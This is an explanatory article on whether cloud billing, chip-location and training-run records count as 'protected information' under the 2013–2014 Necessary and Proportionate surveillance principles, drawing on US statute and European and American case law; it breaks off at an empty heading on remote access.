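# Whether compute usage records are "protected information" under the Necessary and Proportionate principles

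## What are the Necessary and Proportionate principles, and what are compute usage records?

The Necessary and Proportionate principles, formally the International Principles on the Application of Human Rights to Communications Surveillance, are thirteen rules for governments that want information about people's communications. Civil society groups wrote them in 2013 and revised them in 2014. Under the principles, "protected information" includes both the content of messages and non-public records of who wrote to whom, from where and when. The drafters want the law to protect these records as strongly as the messages themselves.

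Compute is the processing power that AI systems run on. Companies that own it or rent it out keep compute usage records, which show who used it, how much they used, where the chips were and what ran on them. Governments have begun to want these records. Whether the principles restrict their access depends on whether the records count as protected information, which is an open question. The drafters had phone companies and internet providers in mind, and no court, UN body or signatory seems to have applied the principles to compute.

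### How the principles came about

A closing note in Necessary and Proportionate's *The Principles* (2014), the final text on the coalition's website, describes how the principles were drafted. More than 40 privacy and security experts met in Brussels in October 2012, and a second meeting followed in Rio de Janeiro that December. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, organised the Rio meeting, and according to the free-expression organisation Article 19 (2018), the UN's Special Rapporteur on freedom of expression took part. EFF then led the drafting with two other campaigning groups, Privacy International and Access (now Access Now), and they finished the first version on 10 July 2013.

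By then Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, had begun to leak documents about mass surveillance by American and British agencies. The leaks started about eight months after the Brussels meeting, so they did not prompt the project, but they were still recent when the coalition launched the principles at the UN Human Rights Council in Geneva that September. HRonlinePH's *Thirteen Principles Against Unchecked Surveillance Launched at United Nations* (2013), a repost of EFF's press release, lists the Special Rapporteur, Frank La Rue, and Navi Pillay, then UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, among the speakers. Pillay had raised the British and American programmes with the Council that week.

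The coalition consulted again from March to May 2014 and then issued the final text, which it calls the authoritative version. (Its website dates this consultation to 2013, which must be a mistake, since the first version did not exist until July of that year.) The drafters describe their changes as "primarily superficial" and say they did not alter the principles' effect. This is hard to reconcile with their change to the proportionality principle. Necessary and Proportionate's *International Principles on the Application of Human Rights to Communications Surveillance* (2013) had allowed a lighter test when the state's purpose put nobody at risk of prosecution or similar harm, and the final text removed that test.

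### Legal standing

The Necessary and Proportionate principles are meant to state what existing human rights law already requires for modern communications. The most important part of that law is Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which forbids arbitrary or unlawful interference with privacy and binds the states that have joined the Covenant. The principles themselves are not a treaty. No government negotiated or ratified them, and a state does not break the law merely by ignoring them. States that have joined the Covenant must comply with a principle where it restates the Covenant correctly, but anything in the principles that goes further is a proposal.

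Some of the principles go beyond settled law, as their drafters admit. In May 2014, EFF and ARTICLE 19 wrote a commentary, Necessary and Proportionate's *Global Legal Analysis*, to explain the legal basis of each principle. They say there that international human rights bodies have not "formally or explicitly endorsed" every approach they suggest, and they promise to mark which parts rely on settled law and which recommend something new. The concept of protected information is partly new. EFF and ARTICLE 19 mean it to cover information that ought to have full protection even if current law gives it little or none. A compute record could therefore meet the definition even if no country's law protected it.

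The principles apply to surveillance at home and abroad for any purpose, including policing, national security, intelligence or "another governmental function". A regulator collecting data on AI companies would therefore not be exempt just because it is a regulator. The duties fall on states. Companies have their own responsibility to respect privacy, which the principles acknowledge but do not spell out.

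More than 400 organisations have signed the principles. Necessary and Proportionate's legal analysis also counts 350,000 individual signatures, as well as endorsements from the British Liberal Democrats' conference and from European, Canadian and German parliamentarians. EFF's *Necessary and Proportionate* (2019), a one-page summary for campaigners, gives the same figure for organisations and adds experts and elected officials from more than 20 countries, but it puts the number of individuals only in the "thousands". Neither account lists a government as a supporter.

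Official bodies began citing the principles early, among them the panel that reviewed US intelligence practice for the President after the Snowden leaks and the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights. The UN human rights office (OHCHR) cited them as expert opinion about what the Covenant means. Article 17 of the Covenant has no clause setting out when a state may limit privacy, so OHCHR's *Report of the High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2014) listed sources for interpreting "arbitrary or unlawful". These included an older set of expert principles on limiting Covenant rights, the practice of the committee that monitors the Covenant, the case law of national and regional courts, and "the views of independent experts". The report cites the Necessary and Proportionate principles in the footnote to that last item.

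The principles have rarely been cited since 2020. In its 2021 judgment on British bulk interception, *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*, the European Court of Human Rights recorded an argument by Access Now, which had intervened in the case, that the British programme violated the principles, but did not present this as its own view. The Court found that the British regime had breached the rights to private life and free expression. However, the Human Rights Law Centre's *European Court of Human Rights holds that mass surveillance is not fundamentally incompatible with human rights law* reports that the Court did not condemn mass surveillance as such. Bulk collection of that kind seems hard to reconcile with the principles, which require the state to show a judge a specific crime or threat before collection starts.

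The Inter-American Court of Human Rights has come much closer to the principles in substance. In October 2023 it ruled against Colombia over decades of spying on CAJAR, a human rights lawyers' collective. EFF, which filed a brief in the case with ARTICLE 19, Privacy International and the Colombian group Fundación Karisma, reports that the Court required prior judicial authorisation before intelligence agencies obtain metadata, location data, IP addresses or "cloud data". EFF traces this holding to the Court's earlier judgment in *Escher v. Brazil*, and does not claim that the Court relied on the principles. A state under the Court's jurisdiction may therefore have a separate legal duty to do much of what the principles require on judicial approval.

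Advocates still use the principles. *Tackling Arbitrary Digital Surveillance in the Americas* (Alimonti, 2026), a guide for governments that EFF published in May, treats them as one of three main references to read alongside the Inter-American case law, and links its tests of necessity and proportionality to them. But EFF and Access Now helped write the principles, so these recent citations are weak evidence that anyone outside the coalition considers them authoritative.

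### The thirteen principles

Under the headings of Necessary and Proportionate's May 2014 text, the principles come to this:

1. Legality: a public statute, clear enough for people to foresee its effects, must authorise any interference with rights.
2. Legitimate aim: surveillance must serve a predominantly important legal interest in a democratic society, and must not discriminate.
3. Necessity: the state must prove that it has no other means of reaching its aim, or none that would do less harm to human rights.
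4. Adequacy: each act of surveillance must be capable of achieving the specific aim behind it.
5. Proportionality: before acting, the state must show a judge a high probability of a serious crime or specific threat, and of finding evidence of it in the information sought, among other conditions.
6. Competent judicial authority: the decision belongs to an impartial judicial body that is independent of the agency doing the surveillance and understands the technology.
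7. Due process: states must publish their procedures, follow them consistently and offer a fair and public hearing.
8. User notification: the state must tell people about a decision to put them under surveillance in time for them to challenge it, unless a judge allows a delay.
9. Transparency: states should publish figures on their requests and on the people affected, and let service providers publish their own.
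10. Public oversight: independent bodies with access to all relevant information, including secret material where appropriate, should check what the state does.
11. Integrity of communications and systems: states should not force companies to build in monitoring tools, to collect or keep data purely for surveillance, or to identify their users.
12. Safeguards for international cooperation: where the laws of more than one state could apply, the one that protects individuals better prevails.
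13. Safeguards against illegitimate access and right to effective remedy: states should make illegal surveillance a crime, keep its results out of court and give redress to those it affected.

### Compute and the records it leaves

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that a computer adjusts step by step as it processes data. This is called training. The developer then deploys the model by running copies of it to answer questions, write code or do other tasks for users. Both stages use computing power, or compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes training as the most compute-intensive part of developing a model. Both stages run on AI chips, which are high-end processors for data centres. Many of these chips descend from graphics processors, which researchers first used to train AI systems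 on a notable scale around 2010 to 2012. A large training run can use thousands of chips in one data centre, connected to work as a single machine.

The usual unit for the size of a training run is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation: one arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers. The total is easy to estimate. Suppose a developer uses 10,000 chips, each capable of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and keeps them at 40% of full speed for 30 days, or about 2.6 million seconds. Multiplying these gives

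10,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 2.6 million ≈ 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

The calculation does not depend on what the model learned or which data it learned from. Someone who knows only the type and number of chips and the hours of use can work out the maximum size of the run by assuming that the chips ran at full speed throughout.

Many developers rent chips by the hour from a cloud provider, a company that runs data centres and sells access to them over the internet. The customer may be an AI company that rents thousands of chips for months, or a student who rents one for an afternoon. In both cases, the provider measures usage so that it can bill the customer.

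A billing record is the provider's record of a customer's identity, payments and metered use. For example, it might show that a particular account, paying with a particular card, rented 64 chips for nine days. A chip-location record shows where an AI chip is, or gives the result of a test that limits where it could be. A training-run log is recorded by a developer's or provider's systems while a model trains. It might show which chips were used, when the run crashed and restarted, and how quickly the model's errors fell.

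Governments want these records for two main reasons. The first is to enforce export controls. If a government bans the sale of advanced chips to a rival country, location records could reveal whether middlemen are reselling them there, and customer records could reveal whether buyers in that country are renting the same chips from data centres elsewhere. The second is to oversee the largest AI systems. General performance has tended to improve predictably with more compute, so the size of a training run is a rough early sign of which models deserve scrutiny. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is also easier to govern than data and algorithms, which are easy to copy and share. Chips are physical objects that only a few companies make, and large clusters of them use enough power to be hard to hide. The measures they discuss include compulsory reports of training compute from cloud providers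 and developers, an international registry of AI chips, and privacy-preserving monitoring of what runs on the chips, though they disagree among themselves about which of these would be desirable. They also list threats to personal privacy and leaks of commercial secrets among the risks, and recommend excluding small-scale computing entirely.

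## What makes information protected, and is using a computer a communication?

The final text of the principles does not mention computing power, so the status of compute usage records depends on its general definitions. Necessary and Proportionate's May 2014 text defines protected information as information that "includes, reflects, arises from, or is about a person's communications" and that the general public cannot readily and easily obtain. Communications, in turn, include "activities, interactions, and transactions transmitted through electronic mediums". Together these definitions give four questions to ask about any record:

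1. Communication: did someone transmit an activity, interaction or transaction electronically?
2. Person: was it a person's communication?
3. Link: does the record include, reflect, arise from or concern that communication?
4. Availability: is the record something that the general public cannot readily obtain?

A record has to pass all four tests. An itemised phone bill passes easily because the call is a communication, the subscriber is a person, the bill arises from the call, and only the subscriber and the phone company normally see it.

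The link between the information and a communication can be quite loose. "Arises from" seems to cover entries that a machine writes as a by-product of a communication, and "about" covers notes that somebody makes later. The principles exclude only information that is both "readily available" and "easily accessible", which leaves a small ambiguity. A paper register in a distant government office may be open to anyone but not easy to access, so its contents might still count as protected. Few compute usage records raise this problem. Cloud providers do not normally publish what their customers do, and a developer that announces the size of a training run has published that figure but not the logs behind it.

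Under the Necessary and Proportionate principles, a state that adopts a new surveillance technique or expands an old one should work out whether it is likely to obtain protected information before it seeks any, and should submit to scrutiny by the courts or another democratic body. If compute records might be protected, a government would therefore have to address the question when it designs a reporting scheme, rather than wait for a customer to raise it.

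### When monitoring makes unprotected information protected

Some information that fails the test can still gain protection because of how a state collects it. The drafters reasoned that pervasive or systematic monitoring can reveal far more about someone than the separate pieces of information do. Under the May 2014 text of Necessary and Proportionate, such monitoring of unprotected information can reach a level that "demands full protection as Protected Information". The July 2013 text called only for "strong protection". The 2014 revision also extended the clause to "invasive techniques", which need not be pervasive.

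The drafters quote two court decisions in support. In *United States v. Maynard* (2010), an American appeals court observed that a month of someone's movements reveals habits that no single trip does. In *Rotaru v. Romania* (2000), the European Court of Human Rights held that even public information can fall within private life once the authorities systematically collect it and keep it on file.

Both decisions concerned facts that outsiders could have seen or looked up, and the clause is probably limited to such facts too. It applies to information "obtained through Communications Surveillance", which by definition already involves a person's communications. The clause can therefore protect a record that is publicly available, but it does not seem to protect one that has no connection to a person's communications. For example, it could cover a government file that combined one researcher's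 public posts about hundreds of training runs, but it would not obviously cover thousands of temperature readings from a chip. However, the drafters may not have intended so strict a limit, since *Maynard* was about a car's movements, not messages.

### Why the drafters rejected the line between content and metadata

EFF and ARTICLE 19 trace the distinction between content and metadata to the postal service. Anyone who handles a letter can read the envelope but not the sealed letter inside. Many legal systems extended this distinction to telephones and the internet, and gave messages much stronger protection than the data around them. In Necessary and Proportionate's legal analysis, the two organisations call the distinction a "rough proxy for privacy" that made sense when an envelope revealed little.

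They argue that it no longer does, partly because an agency that intercepts an email gets the address and the message together, and can order a service provider to hand over stored metadata in bulk, which no post office could have supplied. The data have also become much more detailed. When the European Court of Human Rights first considered telephone metering, in a case that arose in the early 1980s, the records showed only the numbers called and the length of the calls. By 2014, agencies were also seeking callers' billing data, card details, phone models and physical movements. A web address can reveal as much as the page it leads to, and identifying the person behind an internet address can expose everything they have done anonymously from it.

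The distinction is also less natural than it may seem. American wiretapping law treated the identity of the parties to a communication, and even its existence, as part of its "contents" until Congress removed both from the definition in 1986, according to the amendment notes to the U.S. Code's *Definitions*.

In 2014, American courts gave metadata very little constitutional protection. Under the third-party doctrine, people give up their expectation of privacy in information they voluntarily share with a company. Courts applied this to the numbers people dial, and in 2008 a federal appeals court extended it to the addresses on emails and the internet addresses of websites. European courts were more protective but disagreed on how far to go. According to EFF and ARTICLE 19, the European Court of Human Rights gave communications data less protection than content, whereas the EU's Court of Justice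 had just rejected the argument that metadata deserves less. The drafters' demand for equal protection therefore went further than much of the law at the time.

They also rejected the distinctions between stored data and data in transit, and between data at home and data that a company holds. Under the principles, it should therefore not matter that a compute usage record contains no message, or that a cloud provider keeps it. But all these arguments are about how the law should treat records of something that is plainly a communication, such as a letter, a call or a visit to a website. They do not show that renting a computer is a communication.

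### Three ways to read "communications"

Suppose a student rents one AI chip for an afternoon. She connects to the cloud provider from home, uploads some data, starts a training job and logs off. The job runs for six hours, and then she reconnects, downloads the result and pays. Nobody at the provider looks at what she sent. Whether she has communicated depends on how one reads the definition.

On a broad reading, she has. Her session was an interaction and her rental a transaction, and both took place electronically. The drafters chose three wide nouns where "messages" would have been enough for calls and emails, and they introduced their examples with "include", so the list is not complete. Their preamble also expresses concern about information on people's "use of electronic devices". In the July 2013 text this phrase was part of the explanation of "communications metadata", which suggests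 that the drafters did not separate using a device from communicating very sharply. (The 2014 revision kept the phrase but cut the term it explained, and left a broken sentence behind.)

A UN report published three months before the first version of the principles uses similarly wide language. In *Report of the Special Rapporteur*, La Rue (2013) defined communications surveillance to include monitoring information "generated over communications networks". He also listed "resources used" as a type of communications data, and the same phrase appears in a footnote to the principles. The phrase is weak evidence that compute usage records are covered, because it comes straight after books read and searches conducted and so probably refers to online sources, not computing resources.

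The broad reading would also cover card payments, grocery orders, electronic tax returns and signals from a smart thermostat, since all of these are transactions or activities that people transmit electronically. A tax inspector who asked an online shop for its sales records would be carrying out communications surveillance, which the Principles say states should treat as a "highly intrusive act". The drafters might accept some of this. A footnote quotes Justice Sotomayor of the US Supreme Court, who mentioned the "books, groceries and medications" that people buy online when she questioned the third-party doctrine. But she was arguing that customers can keep a privacy interest in what they tell a shop, not defining a communication. It is hard to believe that the drafters meant to put nearly all digital commerce under rules they wrote with wiretaps and phone records in mind.

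A narrow reading avoids this result by limiting communications to exchanges between people. The student has exchanged nothing with anyone, and the provider that counts her chip-hours is like an electricity company reading a meter. Several of the drafters' phrases support this reading. The text refers to "the parties to the communications", and EFF and ARTICLE 19 write about private facts concerning "a person or her correspondents". Article 17 of the Covenant, the binding law behind the principles, also supports it because it protects "correspondence". La Rue thought this word should cover every form of communication, online and offline, but he described the privacy of communications as individuals' ability to "exchange information and ideas".

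The Principles' footnote on metadata counts heavily against the narrow reading. Its examples include websites visited, materials read and searches conducted, and a search usually has no second person at the other end. A defender could reply that communication means sending or receiving ideas in some form, and that people who read or search are at least receiving ideas. That definition fits the footnote better, and it would also cover someone who puts a question to a chatbot, which is much like typing it into a search engine. The student's training job would still fall outside it, unless her instructions to the machine count as ideas.

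Under the remaining approach, which is functional, protection depends on what a record can reveal about a person. EFF and ARTICLE 19 support this directly, writing that the focus should remain "the capability of the information" to expose private facts, alone or combined with other data. They wanted to avoid a category that would become outdated as technology changed. The May 2014 text likewise calls for assessing the character and potential uses of the information in each case. An entry of six chip-hours might not be protected on its own, but it might be when combined with the student's name, address and history of earlier jobs.

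But a record's capacity to reveal private information is not enough to make it protected. A paper medical file can reveal more than any cloud bill without being anyone's communication. The drafters also gave this capacity as their reason for adopting a "singular and all-encompassing definition", not as a further condition that each record must meet. If it were a condition, governments could argue case by case that particular records were harmless, which is close to the treatment of metadata that the drafters were trying to end. The functional approach therefore seems most useful for borderline cases, where something was transmitted but it is unclear whether it was a communication.

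### How American law treats rented computing

The United States has had a legal category for rented computing since 1986, when Congress passed the Stored Communications Act, a chapter of federal criminal law titled *Stored Wire and Electronic Communications and Transactional Records Access* in the U.S. Code. It regulates several kinds of business, including the "remote computing service", which the U.S. Code's *Definitions for chapter* describes as offering the public "computer storage or processing services" through an electronic communications system. A cloud provider that rents AI chips to any paying customer fits this description well. A developer's private cluster falls outside it because it does not serve the public, and the same may be true of a data centre with a single tenant.

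Congress also defined communications in a way close to the broad reading. The Act uses the wiretapping statute's definition, under which an electronic communication is a transfer of "signs, signals, writing, images, sounds, data, or intelligence of any nature" by wire, radio or similar means. The recipient need not be human. The rules on remote computing services apply to communications that a customer sends for storage or processing, and to what the service creates by processing them. The student's training data would therefore qualify, and the model that the chip produced from it might too.

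This is good evidence that a legislature can treat the use of a distant computer as a matter of communications privacy, but it is a limited guide to the principles. Congress wrote exceptions into its definition that the principles lack, including one for signals from tracking devices and one for funds-transfer information that banks store. Congress also kept remote computing services separate from "electronic communication services", which let users send and receive communications. If it had thought that processing data was a way of communicating, it would probably not have needed a separate category for remote computing.

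The Act protects customer records even when they contain no message. A provider may not knowingly give them to a government body unless an exception applies, such as legal process, the customer's consent or an emergency that threatens death or serious injury. Under the U.S. Code's *Voluntary disclosure of customer communications or records* (2010), the provider may give the same records to anyone outside government. Like the principles, these rules mainly address access by the state.

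How much officials must show depends on the type of information. The U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records* sets out the following levels for remote computing services:

| Information | What officials need | Notice to the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of stored or processed communications | A warrant, or else a subpoena or court order | None with a warrant; otherwise in advance, unless the law allows a delay |
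| Other customer records | A warrant, a court order or the customer's consent | None required |
| Name, address, session times, length and types of service, network address, means of payment | A subpoena | None required |

To get the court order, officials must offer "specific and articulable facts" showing reasonable grounds to believe that the records are relevant and material to an ongoing criminal investigation. A regulator that wanted routine reports on every large customer would find this standard hard to meet. Among non-content records, an administrative subpoena would reach only the basic details in the bottom row, so the regulator would probably need the customers' consent or a new statute to get fuller usage records.

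In 2001 Congress expanded the bottom row, adding session times, temporary network addresses and means of payment to the details that a subpoena can reach. A 2018 amendment, the CLOUD Act, confirmed that American authorities can compel a provider to hand over data wherever it is stored. Daskal (2026) explains in *Unpacking and Updating the CLOUD Act* that the amendment changed neither the standards nor the process for compelling disclosure.

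The Necessary and Proportionate principles reject this kind of ranking. The Stored Communications Act therefore gives some support for treating rented computing as part of communications privacy, but none for giving records of it the highest protection.

### The smart-meter case

Those who favour the narrow reading compare compute records to an electricity meter, and tend to assume that a meter reveals little. The Seventh Circuit, an American federal appeals court, questioned that assumption in *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018). Residents of Naperville, Illinois, had challenged the digital meters that the city's public utility was installing in their homes. The old meters had typically given the utility one figure a month. The new ones recorded consumption every 15 minutes, or about 2,900 times a month, and the city kept the data for up to three years. Residents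 could ask for a meter without a wireless connection, but it collected the same data.

Each type of appliance, such as a refrigerator, a television or a lamp for growing plants, uses power in its own pattern, which engineers call a load signature. Researchers can compare a home's readings with a library of these signatures to predict which appliances the home contains and when people use them. The residents alleged that the data also showed when they slept, ate and left the house.

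The court held that collecting the meter data was a search under the Fourth Amendment, which protects Americans against unreasonable searches. It relied on an earlier Supreme Court decision about police pointing a thermal camera at a house, and found the meter data at least as revealing as the thermal images. The city argued that residents had volunteered the information by buying electricity. The court rejected this argument because the city ran the utility itself, so no third party was involved, and because people do not accept near-constant monitoring merely by having power at home.

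The residents still lost, because the court considered the search reasonable. The utility's staff collected the data to run the grid, not to prosecute people, and the city had promised not to give it to the police without a warrant or court order. The judges warned that they might decide differently if the city took readings more often or gave other officials easier access. Lawfare, a legal commentary site, pointed out that the ruling is also limited because the collection may stop being a search once smart meters come into general public use.

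EFF, one of the organisations that led the drafting of the principles, called the decision a landmark, so it thinks metering can threaten privacy. The case supports the functional reading in particular because it shows how the same kind of record can become more sensitive as it becomes more detailed. This could apply to computing too. A monthly total of chip-hours reveals little about the work, but a minute-by-minute record of each chip's activity might allow an expert to infer what sort of program was running. The case is weaker evidence than it looks, because the judges did not test how accurate the inferences were. The appeal concerned whether the residents had a valid claim at all, so the judges took their allegations as true.

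The decision offers much less support for the broad reading. Its reasoning depended on the special status of the home, which a data centre does not have, and the judges never described electricity use as a communication. The Illinois constitution prohibits "interceptions of communications" in the same sentence as unreasonable searches and invasions of privacy, but the residents argued on appeal only that the meters amounted to a search and an invasion of privacy.

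Electricity use also differs from remote computing because a kettle sends nothing to the utility when it boils. Only the meter's report of the power used travels over the network. The student who rents a chip sends the provider her login, data and instructions. It seems fair to call these communications, since the drafters count a web search as one. The chip's six hours of arithmetic are harder to classify, because nothing has to leave the data centre while it works. A record of that arithmetic can still qualify if it "arises from" the instruction that started the job, but this stretches the definition further than a record of the login does, and the case for protecting it depends more on what it reveals about her.

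The hardest case is a developer that trains a model on its own chips in its own building, with no outside provider or rental transaction. Its engineers still send instructions over an internal network, which would satisfy the broad reading, but the resulting records may reveal much about the company's methods and almost nothing about the engineers' private lives.

### Companies and individuals

The largest users of computing power are companies, and the principles do not settle whether a company's communications count as protected information. The definition refers to "a person's communications", and lawyers often use "person" to include organisations. The American wiretapping statute expressly includes partnerships, trusts and corporations, but the principles contain no equivalent list. Much of the surrounding language, such as the warning that metadata can reveal someone's medical conditions,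 race or sexual orientation, fits only human beings.

The 2014 revision made the position less clear. The July 2013 text required states to notify "individuals" of surveillance and give redress to "affected individuals". The final text changed these terms to "those whose communications are being surveilled" and "those affected", which could include a company. But it also added a requirement to publish the number of "individuals" affected, and kept the provision that international agreements should apply the law that better protects "individuals".

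EFF and ARTICLE 19 cite cases that organisations brought. In *Liberty v. United Kingdom* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights found that Britain had violated the privacy of two Irish non-governmental organisations by monitoring their communications. In *Bosphorus v. Ireland* (2005), the court accepted that a Turkish company came within Irish jurisdiction after Ireland impounded its aircraft. But the commentary uses both cases to show that a state can owe duties to those outside its territory. It does not discuss whether companies have privacy rights under the principles.

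Even if companies are not "persons" under the principles, some of their records could be protected because they concern people. A company's cloud account may show which employee logged in, from where and at what hour, and those communications are the employee's as well as the company's. A record that a company with thousands of staff used 10,000 chips in March doesn't identify anyone, but a one-person start-up's record may be almost the same as a record of its founder's own use.

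## Do cloud billing and customer records count?

A cloud provider calculates a customer's bill from a detailed history of what the customer used and when. Whether that history counts as protected information depends on what it contains and whose it is.

### What a provider records

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examined these records as a tool for regulating AI, when President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI was beginning to give American cloud providers record-keeping duties. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The paper reports that providers often collect a wide range of data on customers and their computing jobs, for billing, marketing, improving the service and meeting legal obligations. At a minimum, a provider has billing information and some basic technical data on how its hardware is used.

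Amazon Web Services, one of the largest providers, lets customers download a usage report with a line for each resource and each hour. Its columns include the account that pays, the account that used the resource, the type of machine, the region, the start and end times, the quantity and any labels the customer chose to include. Amazon keeps a separate activity log of who made each request and the internet address it came from.

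For the student who rented one chip for an afternoon, the provider's records might look like this:

| Field | Example | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Account identity | Her name, email and home address | Who is behind everything else on the account |
| Payment | A card number, an amount and a date | A link to her bank and her other purchases |
| Chip type and quantity | One H100 | The rough scale of her work |
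| Region | A data centre in Frankfurt | Where the chip was |
| Start and end times | 14:10 to 20:10 | Her habits, if there are many sessions |
| Internet address | Her home connection | Roughly where she was when she logged in |
| Project label | "thesis-depression-study" | The subject of her work, in her own words |

The project label is the most revealing field. It hardly counts as metadata, because the student wrote the text and sent it to the provider. Amazon advises customers not to put personal or confidential information in labels, since its billing service can access them, but customers may ignore the advice.

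The internet address and login times clearly "arise from" her communications with the provider. Her name and card number are subscriber data, which is the term EFF and ARTICLE 19 use for data about an account's owner in the legal analysis for Necessary and Proportionate. They want it to have the same protection as the rest. The chip type, region and quantity have the weakest link to any communication.

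### From a bill to the size of a training run

Suppose an AI company rents 2,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip released in 2022, for 30 days. Its bill shows 1.44 million chip-hours. An H100 can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and 30 days is about 2.6 million seconds. If the chips averaged 40% of full speed, the company used

2,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 2.6 million ≈ 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

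A government could make this estimate without knowing the number of chips. If it knew the company had paid $4.3 million and the provider charged $3 per chip-hour, it could divide the payment by the price to get roughly the same 1.44 million chip-hours.

The 40% figure is the least certain. Customers who reserve chips usually pay for idle time too, so the bill does not show how much of the chips' capacity was used. At full speed, they would have performed about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a report by the American think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), explains that chips calculate faster when they use fewer bits for each number, though this typically causes more errors. An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which would raise the maximum to about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, the level above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a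 general-purpose model poses systemic risk. A regulator could conclude from the bill that this company probably stayed well below the EU's threshold, provided that it had not used other chips elsewhere.

The bill would not show whether the company trained one large model, trained fifty small ones or ran a chatbot for its users. Heim and colleagues think that providers could probably learn to tell these apart from basic technical data about the hardware. Providers would currently need direct access to the customer's code and data to find out what kind of data went into a model or whether the developer ran a particular safety test.

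These records could be valuable to a competitor, who might use them to work out when the company's next model is due. But they contain very little information about any person. At most, they might include the names of the employee who opened the account and the engineers who logged in.

### One person's bill

Suppose a nurse rents a single H100 from 11 p.m. to 2 a.m., four nights a week, for three months. On the same assumptions, she uses about 2 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, or roughly 1/9,000 of the company's total, so a regulator of advanced AI would have no reason to care about her.

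Her records contain the same fields as the company's but reveal much more about a person. They suggest when she is awake and which nights she works at the hospital. A two-week gap might be a holiday or an illness. If her logins start coming from a different home connection, she may have moved or started spending nights with someone. A label might name a medical condition or a political cause.

Some of these inferences could be wrong. She might schedule her jobs to start at 11 p.m. because chips are cheaper then, and be asleep when they run. The login times and internet addresses are better evidence of what she was doing than the chip-hours.

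The two examples suggest that compute usage records that are more useful for overseeing AI tend to be less personal. A government that asked only about very large customers would learn most of what it wanted and collect little about private individuals. Heim and colleagues would similarly concentrate on customers whose computing jobs cost at least tens of millions of dollars, and on high-level information about them.

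### "Non-confidential" information

Heim and colleagues describe the data that would reveal the type and size of a computing job as "non-confidential information" that providers can largely access already. They contrast it with the customer's code, training data and model, which providers should not need to inspect. The contrast reasonably describes what a customer most wants to keep secret. Heim and colleagues also acknowledge that oversight has to be balanced against privacy.

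Calling these records "non-confidential" makes no difference under the principles, however, because a provider's access to its own customers' bills does not make them public. The term also treats records about a job as less sensitive than the job's contents, and the drafters rejected that ranking of metadata below content.

Heim and colleagues support their proposal by citing other businesses that already keep records for the state, such as airlines and banks. They also cite communications companies, which some governments require to retain information on customers' activities. This precedent is awkward because the drafters oppose such laws. Necessary and Proportionate's legal analysis quotes the EU's Court of Justice, which in *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014) called retaining communications data for possible official access a "particularly serious interference" with fundamental rights.

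### What courts have said about similar records

The closest judicial precedent for a cloud bill is probably *Malone v. United Kingdom* (1984). James Malone, an antique dealer charged with handling stolen goods, complained to the European Court of Human Rights about the tapping of his phone and about "metering", the use of a device that printed the numbers dialled from a telephone and the time and length of each call. The Post Office, which then ran the British phone network, made these records from signals it received as the provider, without listening to the calls.

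The Court accepted that a phone company may legitimately keep such records, for example to charge subscribers correctly. But it held that giving them to the police without the subscriber's consent interfered with the right to respect for private life and correspondence. British law had no clear rules on when the Post Office could hand over the records, so the interference was unlawful.

Much of this applies directly to cloud providers, which also meter their customers for good commercial reasons and from signals that they themselves receive. However, the Court emphasised the numbers dialled, which it called an "integral element" of the communications. A dialled number identifies the other party to a call, and nothing on a bill for chip-hours does that. *Malone* therefore supports treating a record as private even if the provider needs it for billing, but it does not establish that every metered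 quantity is part of a communication.

*Copland v. United Kingdom* (2007) partly fills this gap. Lynette Copland's employer, a state-run college in Wales, monitored her by looking at phone bills, the addresses and times of her emails, and the websites she visited, with the date and length of each visit. The Court found that collecting and storing this information without her knowledge interfered with her privacy, even though the college had obtained the phone bills legitimately and had not used the information against her. No law at the time authorised the monitoring, so the Court again ruled against Britain.

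Two aspects of the case matter for cloud records. The Court protected records of website visits, which may involve only a person and a machine. Copland was also using her employer's phone and internet connection, which suggests that employees can have a privacy interest in records of an account that belongs to someone else.

The third case, *Benedik v. Slovenia* (2018), was about identifying an account holder. Swiss police had found an internet address that someone was using to share child sexual abuse images. Without a court order, Slovenian police asked the internet provider who had been using the address, and the provider named the subscriber, the father of the man later convicted. The government compared this with looking up a name in a phone book. The Court disagreed because the name could not be separated from the online activity it exposed. It found a violation because the law was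 unclear and offered too little protection against abuse.

Two years later, in *Breyer v. Germany*, the Court reached a different result. Germany required phone companies to record the name, address and date of birth of everyone who bought a prepaid SIM card. The Court considered this a limited interference and found no violation, partly because the data did not show whom anyone had called or when. A bare list of a cloud provider's customers would resemble the German records. A bill that combines a name with session times and project labels is closer to the data in *Benedik*, although it usually reveals less than a list of shared files.

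These judgments interpret the European Convention on Human Rights, not the principles, and none involved rented computing. The violations in *Malone*, *Copland* and *Benedik* also arose from missing or inadequate laws. The cases are good evidence that billing and subscriber records can fall within the right to privacy, but they do not show that a state must meet the principles' strict test before obtaining them.

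American constitutional law suggests the opposite. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), police were investigating a robbery and threatening phone calls to the victim. Without a warrant, they asked the phone company to record the numbers dialled from the home of a suspect, Michael Smith. The Supreme Court held that this was not a search. The Court reasoned, as quoted in the legal analysis, that phone users know the company has "facilities for recording this information" and records it for legitimate business purposes.

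The reasoning in *Smith* fits a cloud bill even better than a phone call, since a customer who pays by the hour must know that the provider is counting the hours. Three years earlier, in *United States v. Miller*, the Court had treated bank records the same way. It has since refused to apply the doctrine to long histories of a mobile phone's location, but it did not overrule *Smith*. American customers therefore depend mostly on statutes, such as the Stored Communications Act, to protect their cloud bills.

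The principles are in line with Justice Marshall's dissent in *Smith*. He wrote that "Privacy is not a discrete commodity, possessed absolutely or not at all", and argued that people do not freely accept the risk of surveillance when they have no realistic alternative to using a phone. The second argument is somewhat weaker for computing, because a hobbyist can train a small model on a home computer, though someone who needs an H100 for an evening has little choice but to rent one.

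### The American rule on remote access

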